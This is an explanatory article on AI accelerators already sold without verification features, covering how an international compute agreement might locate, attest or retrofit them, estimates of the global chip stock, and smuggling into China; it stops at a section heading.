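# AI chips already in use without verification features, and whether verification can be added to them

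## AI accelerators, verification and what counts as legacy stock

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do many of them at once, far faster than an ordinary processor. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw 3D images. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU, while Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same AI work with different designs. The installed stock is all the accelerators that have been sold and still work, whoever owns them.

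Some researchers and governments want international agreements on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to test powerful models before wide release. States may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot tell whether their rivals do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Here, the owner is the party that holds the chips (the paper's "Prover"), and the verifier is the party that checks. Companies have already bought millions of accelerators without such checking in mind. Whether a later agreement could work despite those chips depends on what a verifier needs to learn about them and how much of that the existing hardware allows.

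### From one chip to a cluster

Training a leading model takes many accelerators, so builders group them into servers and then network the servers together. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory between them, two Intel processors that run the operating system, eight network cards for traffic to other servers, and a small management computer that lets technicians control the server remotely. It draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. According to Nvidia, four switch chips connect each H100 to all the others at 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Servers exchange data over a network called InfiniBand. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists its speed as 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes each way, which is about a ninth of the speed inside the server. Training software splits the model and its data across all the chips, which continually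 exchange intermediate results so that thousands of them can work as one machine.

Baker and colleagues call a use of computing power large-scale if it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and they estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips. A hundred thousand H100s would fill 12,500 DGX servers and could draw about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling.

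### Why computing power

Figures of that size are part of the reason for choosing to verify computing power ("compute"). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and finished models. It is detectable, since training needs physical facilities and a great deal of electricity; excludable, since governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable, since one can count operations. Electricity is also physical and countable, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has much broader uses than AI chips do.

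Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, a covert data center may be hard to find, and few companies make the chips. A verifier who tracks chips from the factory onward can account for all new production, but not for chips that left the factory before tracking began.

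The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, stresses that better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability. A fixed number of old chips can therefore support more capable models over time.

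### Four questions about a chip

A verifier may want to know whether a chip exists, who owns it, where it is, how much it is computing, and what it is computing.

Establishing that a chip exists and who owns it depends mostly on records. CNAS reported in 2024 that neither chip exporters nor the US Department of Commerce could reliably tell who held a chip after export. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for future hardware, would have an international body monitor the relevant factories and keep a register of all powerful AI chips. Chips already sold would have to enter such a register through declarations, sales records or searches.

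Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to verify where chips are. In the low-tech one, inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and leave cameras to check that none are removed. In the high-tech one, a chip can answer signals from servers at known locations. The response delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server, which may be enough to show that it is not in a given country.

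The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the duration. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, a thousand H100s would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold, and ten thousand would need 29. A verifier who misses nine tenths of an owner's chips will therefore understate the possible training run tenfold, however well the meters on the rest work. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Their designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat.

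What a chip is computing is the hardest thing to establish. The same chip can train a new model and, an hour later, answer customers' questions. According to Ansari, software that sorts workloads by signs such as power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. In a stricter method, the verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust and compares the results.

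A verification regime needs a good answer to each of the questions. Baker and colleagues reason that an owner who wants to cheat will try to evade the check least likely to catch them, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Chips missing from every register could be that part.

### One server, from power-on to a running job

What an existing chip can contribute depends on a few security components. A DGX H100 uses most of them each time it starts.

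When a server powers on, a small security processor inside each H100 starts before the operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it runs from read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This is the chip's root of trust, the circuitry and built-in keys from which its other security checks start. Everything else that loads must pass a check that traces back to it.

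Firmware loads next. This low-level software runs on the chip or its board and controls how the hardware starts and behaves. On the H100, some of it is stored on the board. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced the start-up sequence in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and found that other parts, including the program that manages the GPU's resources, typically come with Nvidia's driver releases and load from the server's memory. Nvidia can therefore change part of the firmware on chips it sold years ago if the owner installs the new release.

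Before any of this firmware runs, the chip checks its signature. Nvidia marks software as its own with a signing key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number, but producing a valid one requires the secret number. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney, 2023), secure boot on the H100 allows only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A treaty body that wrote its own monitoring firmware for the H100 would therefore need Nvidia to sign it.

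Meanwhile, the server's ordinary processors have started the operating system, which loads the driver, the software that other programs use to send work to the GPU. The driver waits until the security processor is ready, then passes it the location of the remaining firmware along with the signatures. If the signatures are valid, the firmware starts, and the GPU can start work.

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running. Ordinary jobs do not need it, but an outsider who wanted proof of these facts would ask for it. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each H100 and destroys all other copies. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The GPU returns a report containing that number and digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signed with a key that the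 burned-in key certifies. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A match is good evidence that the chip is a genuine H100 running known firmware, but it does not show where the chip is or what model it is training.

The H100 offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep a workload secret from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a way for a remote party to verify what is running before trusting it. That party is typically a customer renting the machine, so a treaty verifier would be using attestation for a different purpose.

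### Three kinds of legacy chip

Legacy stock means the installed chips that were on the market before verification became a requirement and that no outside party can currently verify. A chip can leave the legacy stock through retrofit, which is the addition of a way to verify it after sale, using software, firmware or external equipment. Which chips count as legacy stock also depends on what an agreement requires to be verified. Fewer chips would be unverifiable under an agreement that covered only their location than under one that covered what each chip was computing.

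No international agreement of this kind exists yet, so nearly all installed chips would count as legacy stock if one took effect tomorrow. The closest thing to an exception is the chips monitored by Fleet Intelligence, a program that operators install on their own servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can show US export officials the identity and location of their chips. The program covered just over 100,000 GPUs at that point.

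The remaining chips fall into three groups, which need different remedies. Sorting first by whether the verifier knows a chip's location and owner, and then by its hardware, helps keep the groups from overlapping.

**Unequipped chips** have a known owner and site but no security hardware that a verifier could use. The main example is Nvidia's A100, from the Ampere generation, which does have some security features. Nertney traces their gradual development from checks on start-up firmware in the older V100 to a separate microcontroller in Ampere servers that tests whether the firmware is still valid. Full confidential computing arrived only with the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Intel's attestation service lists only the H100 and the newer B200 as supported Nvidia GPUs, though Intel says others that it hasn't validated may also work. A data center full of A100s would therefore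 need verification equipment outside the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, or sensors that record such things as power use. Failing that, the owner would have to replace the chips.

**Dormant chips** have usable security hardware that is not switched on for verification. Nertney describes the H100's mode without confidential computing as "standard H100 operation", and a company running its H100s that way has broken no rule. An administrator can turn the features on by sending a command, even remotely through the management computer, and resetting the GPU. The server also needs a central processor that supports confidential computing, and someone outside the company needs the right to demand the attestation report. Verification also depends on the service used, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100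 but offers attestation only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while Intel's service attests the H100. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the company was examining options for Hopper and Ampere. Switching the features on may still not be enough, since CNAS warns that such commercial security hardware does not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

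**Untraced chips** are those whose location or owner the verifier does not know, whatever security hardware they contain. CNAS recounts how one smuggler reportedly got 2,400 accelerators into China. A front company in Malaysia bought them through a reseller and put them in a data center there so that inspectors would find nothing wrong, and the smuggler sent them on to China after the inspection. The case shows how a single inspection can fail, because the chips were in Malaysia when the inspectors came. No setting or sensor helps until somebody finds the chips, which requires investigators to use sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence services. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects that intelligence agencies with AI support could discover and stop rogue stockpiles before they did real harm. That seems possible, but it is a forecast about future agencies, and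 the 2,400 chips reportedly weren't stopped. Once investigators find an untraced H100, they still have to switch on its security features or attach equipment to it, as with any other H100.

### Unverified, smuggled and obsolete

Unverified chips are those that outsiders cannot check, however the chips were obtained, and most need not have been smuggled. An H100 that an American company bought openly and runs in its own data center is unverified if no outside party can check its use. Conversely, a location check might place a smuggled chip in a forbidden country, which would answer one of the verifier's questions without making the chip legal. An untraced chip is not necessarily smuggled either, because its owner may have bought and resold it lawfully but kept poor records.

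Calling a chip obsolete means judging that it is no longer worth running, which doesn't follow from its age or from missing security features. The A100 is hard to verify and two generations behind Blackwell, yet Nvidia's support list for version 7.5 of its AI Enterprise software still includes A100 servers alongside Blackwell ones. A new Blackwell chip can also go unverified if its owner never installs the monitoring program and no rule requires it.

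## The argument that chips already sold defeat a later agreement

If states agreed on limits for AI, chipmakers could build verification into every accelerator they made from then on, but the chips already in data centers would stay as they are. An owner who wanted to break the rules could do it on the old hardware. Set out in full, this worry has four premises:

1. There is a large stock of accelerators that no outsider can verify.
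2. An owner could hide or withhold enough of that stock to break the rule in question.
3. Those chips stay usable for as long as the rule matters.
4. Nobody can bring them under verification afterwards.

The argument's conclusion, that a regime built on new chips alone fails, follows from the first three premises. Premise 4 rules out the obvious fix, which is to bring the old chips into the regime as well. Someone who thinks that old chips defeat every agreement based on computing power therefore needs all four premises.

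None of the writers discussed below accepts the whole argument. They mostly agree that a stock of chips without verification features exists, but differ on how much harm it could do and whether anyone can fix it.

### Who accepts which premise

The least disputed point is that a large stock of unverifiable chips exists. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme in which chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, so that inspectors can later check which training run produced them. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and that these "may not be retrofittable nor even locatable by governments". By late 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of existing chips in the millions and knew of no central effort to track them.

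*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that every delay in building mechanisms into new chips adds to the number of chips that are harder to govern. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay that forecasts when such mechanisms might arrive, lists "legacy compute" among the main governance challenges for the same reason.

CNAS (2024) is more optimistic about the hardware. Its January report found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features that on-chip governance would need. This suggests that some of the existing stock would be easier to bring under a later agreement, but it doesn't refute premise 1, since chips with dormant features are still unverified.

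Premise 3 depends on how long old chips stay useful compared with how long the rule has to hold. Shavit expects that older chips may gradually matter less as newer ones get faster. But better algorithms make old chips more useful, and Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that the spread of knowledge makes a capability cheaper to reproduce once it has been demonstrated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

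Baker and colleagues accept that violations will get easier and conclude that no agreement could hold back a capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If that is the aim, old chips only have to be inadequate for reaching a new capability during the few years states need to prepare.

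Premise 4 is more disputed, and Baker and colleagues make points that support both sides. They doubt that the security features inside current chips would withstand a determined state, and they estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. But they think a verifier could perhaps trace many existing chips after the fact, and that external monitoring devices could work even on chips with poor security.

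Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They expect that strong political will, new laws and the small number of chip companies could help governments find a significant fraction of existing chips. Technicians could then seal chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a small secure processor to monitor the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this equipment would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install.

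Some ideas for new chips may also work for old ones. Kulp and colleagues at RAND discussed limiting how much data newly made chips could exchange outside a small group, which would prevent many groups of chips from being combined for one training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that network equipment, cameras and inspections could impose the same limit on chips already in use.

All of this still depends on finding the chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider less reliable than adding mechanisms to new chips at the factory. Premise 4 therefore seems too strong for chips with a known owner and site, although much of the equipment still needs development. It may well be true for untraced chips. The argument then depends on premise 2 and on whether enough chips stay out of reach for someone to break the rule.

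Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to stating premise 2 outright. They propose pairing each new AI chip with a processor that can prove what the chip has done. One way they list to get around such a system is to stockpile legal chips that lack the processor and train forbidden models on them. They add that this matters only if the aim is a norm that binds everyone. It would not undermine an agreement that limits only what particular companies do on particular machines. In practice, they think, most policy goals need some assurance about everyone. Still, they expect that a regime could govern the most powerful models despite small amounts of unregistered computing power.

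Shavit similarly argues that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs a verifier can reliably detect, and that rules about smaller runs are unenforceable. AI accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell those jobs from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the logging scheme, and their owners could openly leave them unmonitored.

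### A cheater who needs to look compliant

Premise 2 also depends on how much cheating the verification has to prevent. Shavit assumes that the owner is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if they can still appear to comply. Such an owner complies if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

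A regime can work against a covert cheater if any evasion is either likely to be discovered or too small to matter. This weakens premise 2, because showing that some chips could escape the verifier is no longer enough. The owner must be able to hide enough chips to make a real difference, and must expect them to stay hidden until the work is finished.

Shavit's inspection scheme applies this standard to chips the verifier knows about. Inspectors pick chips at random and need to find only one that took part in a forbidden run. The more chips a run uses, the sooner they will find one. Suppose there are ten million H100s in the world and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month of its end. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check roughly 6,000 chips a year to catch a run of about 10^26 operations. For a run the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 language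 model, they would have to check 2.4 million. The scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the threshold. Shavit reasons that missing smaller runs may have limited consequences, because models improve slowly with extra computing power.

Random checks cannot reach chips missing from the register. A hidden project that uses them risks exposure through the people and buildings it needs. Scher and Thiergart describe how a state might spread 100,000 H100s over 20 data centers. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. They think a state would readily accept a training run that cost 30 percent more because of the distance between sites.

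But 20 sites also create 20 chances of exposure. If each site had a 10 percent chance of being exposed during the run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 88 percent. Both assumptions are only illustrative. One security service would probably guard all the sites, so a state that was good at keeping one secret would be good at keeping the others.

The standard does not help against a state willing to break the agreement openly, and it deters less when a state has a great deal to gain from cheating. Scher and Thiergart consider governments that might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they set a much stricter target than Shavit does. They want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A state that would otherwise have used 100,000 chips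 could then hide no more than about 1,000, though a training run on even that many could pass the EU's threshold within a year.

### How the rule changes the argument

Whether a hidden stock is big enough depends on what the agreement forbids. For rules on training, the table again assumes that an H100 achieves 40 percent of its peak speed and that the owner is willing to wait a year. Finishing in three months would require four times as many chips.

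| Size of training run (operations) | H100s running for a year | Share of a stock of one million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.008% |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.08% |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 0.8% |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 8% |

**A cap on the largest training runs** is where premise 2 is weakest. To break a cap of 10^27 operations, an owner with a million H100s would have to hide 79,000 of them for a year, along with about 100 megawatts of power. The cap would therefore hold even if the verifier lost track of one chip in twenty. That standard is demanding but not absurd, and it fits the large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want to oversee. Verification is harder if several owners pool their hidden chips, so Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock. For runs of 10^25 operations, Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer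 than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate again covers only registered chips.

**A low threshold** reverses the result. A run of 10^24 operations needs 79 H100s, or ten servers, for a year. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.99 percent of the million chips, and no inventory is likely to be that exact. Shavit's scheme leaves out small training runs for a similar reason, and Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and estimates may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

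The two rules are also connected. As algorithms improve, a cap has to fall to keep blocking the same capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 10^24 in a little over six years. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers will likely have to monitor much more computing power over time. A cap that rises with the most advanced models avoids this problem, but it doesn't keep older capabilities scarce.

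**A rule on how models are used** is even harder to enforce by tracking chips. Training a leading model takes many accelerators, but running a finished one takes far fewer, and small models already run on laptops. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards. Premise 2 is therefore true if the rule forbids every instance of some use, but old accelerators are hardly the reason, because the rule would be just as hard to enforce if every data-center chip had perfect verification.

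A rule that covers only large-scale deployment would be harder to evade with a hidden cluster, because offering a model to millions of people takes many chips. Baker and colleagues include such deployment in what their methods could cover. Another approach, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to keep the model's weights inside a few well-guarded data centers and monitor those closely, so that a hidden cluster elsewhere would have nothing to run. This would fail if the weights leaked even once, and security that could keep out the most capable states may take many years to build.

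**A rule on where exported chips may be** has no threshold, since a single chip in a forbidden country violates it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, so chips sold earlier could not violate that requirement. A rule that also covered earlier chips would start with many violations. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets.

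Premise 4 is also at its weakest here. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, checks that locate a chip from its response delay could start soon because they use functions that advanced chips already have. Partial coverage is also more useful here than under a low training threshold, where ten missing servers are enough to break the rule. If a verifier could locate nine tenths of exported chips, smugglers could divert only the remaining tenth, although those chips would probably go to the buyers the rule was meant to exclude.

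## How much unverified computing power exists and who holds it

Whether an owner could hide enough chips to break a rule depends partly on how many exist. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI chip sales. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Fewer were running then, because new servers take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were in operation if the delay between sale and use was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

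The stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on company accounts through about October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, last updated on November 24, 2026, includes a finding from that month that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since the end of 2025, it now stands at nearly 50 million H100-equivalents, though this is an extrapolation, not an Epoch AI estimate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, at the start of the AI boom, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

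Almost all of this computing power is unverified. Even if the roughly 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program were all top Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the program would cover only about half a percent of a stock equivalent to 50 million H100s.

### Estimating sales from company accounts

Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware. Researchers use remarks from earnings calls to divide this revenue among chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated average price. They can check the results against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper and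 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. These are fairly close, but the Blackwell estimate is more than 400,000 chips below Nvidia's figure.

The evidence for other designers is weaker. To estimate the number of Google's TPUs, the researchers divide their estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, by a price per chip estimated from production costs. The Amazon figures are based mainly on one company disclosure and the size of a few large data centers, and the Huawei figures come from outside analysts. Most of the 90 percent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

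The unit is also approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by a chip's peak speed in low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic relative to the H100's. A chip's real speed depends on the job, and the comparison works better for training than for running finished models, which often depends more on memory. The count leaves out gaming GPUs, chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and everything Nvidia sold before 2022. It includes retired chips, but Epoch AI thinks this makes little difference because recent sales are much larger than old ones.

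### Makeup by designer and generation

Retrofit options depend on the chip, so the makeup of the stock matters as much as its size. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly central estimates from late January 2026. The estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and they end in either autumn 2025 or at the end of that year. The total is about 18 million H100-equivalents rather than 20 million because the data for the last quarter were incomplete.

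| Chips | Units sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 | 4.6 | 26% |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 35% |
| Google TPU | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% |

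Ampere chips, which would need outside equipment, make up only about 2 percent. This is an underestimate because it leaves out chips sold before 2022, and Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020. Even if Nvidia sold as many before 2022 as afterwards, the share would be under 4 percent.

Hopper and Blackwell, whose security features are probably dormant on most chips, together account for 61 percent. Their share of the stock of Nvidia chips has very likely risen since, because the company had recorded no sales of Blackwell's successor, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

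The other 37 percent comes from designers whose chips Nvidia's tools do not cover. The company that designs TPUs or Amazon's chips usually also owns them, so it would be vouching for itself. Nvidia supplies the reference values for attesting an H100 in a Microsoft data center, whereas Google would supply them for a TPU in its own data center. Huawei's chips nearly all go to Chinese customers, and any retrofit that needs the vendor's help would need cooperation from Huawei, a Chinese company.

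### Owners and locations

A few hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

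OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI hardware from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic used 1.2 million. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, they used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the total sold. A verifier who questioned only AI developers would therefore miss most of the stock, whereas questioning the chips' owners would also cover most of the chips that developers rent.

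An American company may build in Malaysia or Norway, so ownership does not show where computing power is located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 analysis of customs records and Chinese production. The analysis estimated that about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent elsewhere. China's share is about twice what its companies own in the ownership estimate. Smuggled chips, which the ownership estimate omits, could account for much of the difference, though the two estimates also cover different periods.

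Country-level figures don't show which buildings hold the chips. The data centers that Epoch AI has mapped hold a minority of the world's stock, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists publicly known clusters as of July 1, 2026, with 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in operation. That is about 8 percent of the Hopper chips and 4 percent of the Ampere chips in the table above. The figures are exact for government supercomputers but are estimates for the much larger private fleets. Owners presumably know where their chips are, so a law requiring them to report the locations could close much of this gap.

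### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips are the ones owners are least likely to report. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The researchers used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. One starts from known allegations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. After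 allowing for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, the researchers arrived at an estimate of 530,000.

The second method is based on the market inside China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the market, which gives about 700,000.

The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The first assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The researchers consider anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and that uncertainty accounts for much of the final range.

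Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. Two researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to the end of 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The estimates CSIS cited, of more than a million smuggled chips, are near the top of Epoch AI's range for the number of chips, as opposed to computing power. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems more likely. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably undermined US export controls significantly.

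### A training run on one percent of the stock

A small fraction of the stock is enough for a very large training run. Suppose an owner has 150,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5 × 10^26 operations

About 150,000 chips made up 1 percent of the January 2026 figure of 15 million, but would be about 0.3 percent of a stock of nearly 50 million.

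The result matches the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a model from xAI (now part of SpaceX). Developers have probably done larger runs since. According to the same summary, the computing power used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. A run five times as large would need 750,000 H100s for the same 100 days.

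The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A developer who trained in 8-bit formats at the same efficiency would need only about 75,000 H100s, so the 1 percent figure may be too high.

Matching the computing power of 150,000 H100s would take about 60,000 Blackwell GPUs or around 480,000 A100s. That many A100s would be nearly half of all the Ampere chips Nvidia has sold since 2022, and nobody is likely to assemble them in secret. So Ampere chips, which are the hardest to verify from within, are a minor threat to a cap on the largest training runs. They matter more under a lower cap, since about 2,500 A100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within a year.

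The calculation also assumes a network fast enough for all 150,000 chips to work on one model. Single sites of this size exist, such as Colossus 1, the data center xAI built in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. But 150,000 H100s in DGX servers could draw about 190 megawatts, not counting cooling, which would be hard to conceal at one site. If the owner spread the chips across multiple sites and the 30 percent penalty in Scher and Thiergart's scenario only added time, the run would last about 130 days instead of 100.

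### The large owners and everyone else

Five companies hold 71 percent of the stock, so a verifier could find most of it by asking them for their inventories and comparing the answers with chipmakers' sales records. All five are American, so the US government could compel them to answer. Other states would still want to check the answers themselves, especially if they suspected the US government of helping to hide a project.

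Outside estimates would be too imprecise to replace inventories and inspections. The 90 percent range for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million. If Google left a cluster of 150,000 out of its declaration, only 3 percent of its computing power, outside estimates could miss it.

Still, hiding chips at a hyperscaler would mean falsifying the records of a large company that inspectors already know to visit. Chips would be easier to hide in the remaining 29 percent of the stock, which was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over a million of these and SpaceXAI around 600,000. Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of the other 4 million or so. Most smuggled chips are probably counted in this last group, because front companies outside China bought them. The share outside the hyperscalers has been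 shrinking, but the computing power it represents has grown because the total stock tripled in 2025.

A cheater would need less than 3 percent of this remainder for the 150,000-chip run. The smuggled chips alone would be enough in number, even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but they are scattered among many buyers. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A state would have to gather the chips or link them together before it could use them for the 150,000-chip run, and either step could expose the project. A smaller run would require neither. If the 2,000 chips in that single order were H100s, their buyer could reach the EU's threshold in about five months.

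## How long accelerators keep working and stay worth running

A hidden stock of chips matters only while the chips still work and their owner still wants to run them. Published estimates of this period range from one to eight years, partly because they are based on different definitions of a chip's lifetime.

An accelerator's physical life ends when it fails and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to replace it or switch it off, which can happen while it still works. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its books, also called the depreciation schedule. A company that pays $30,000 for an H100 can record a cost of $10,000 a year for three years or $5,000 a year for six, which changes its reported profits but not how long the chip works.

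"Three years" and "six years" are each used in more than one of these senses. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon depreciated its servers over three years for accounting purposes until January 2020, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six by 2024. But three years is also an anonymous engineer's upper limit on how long a busy GPU survives, and six is roughly how long the Summit supercomputer ran. Amazon's accounts don't refute the engineer's estimate of when GPUs fail, because a depreciation period is a bookkeeping choice.

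### The source of "three years at most"

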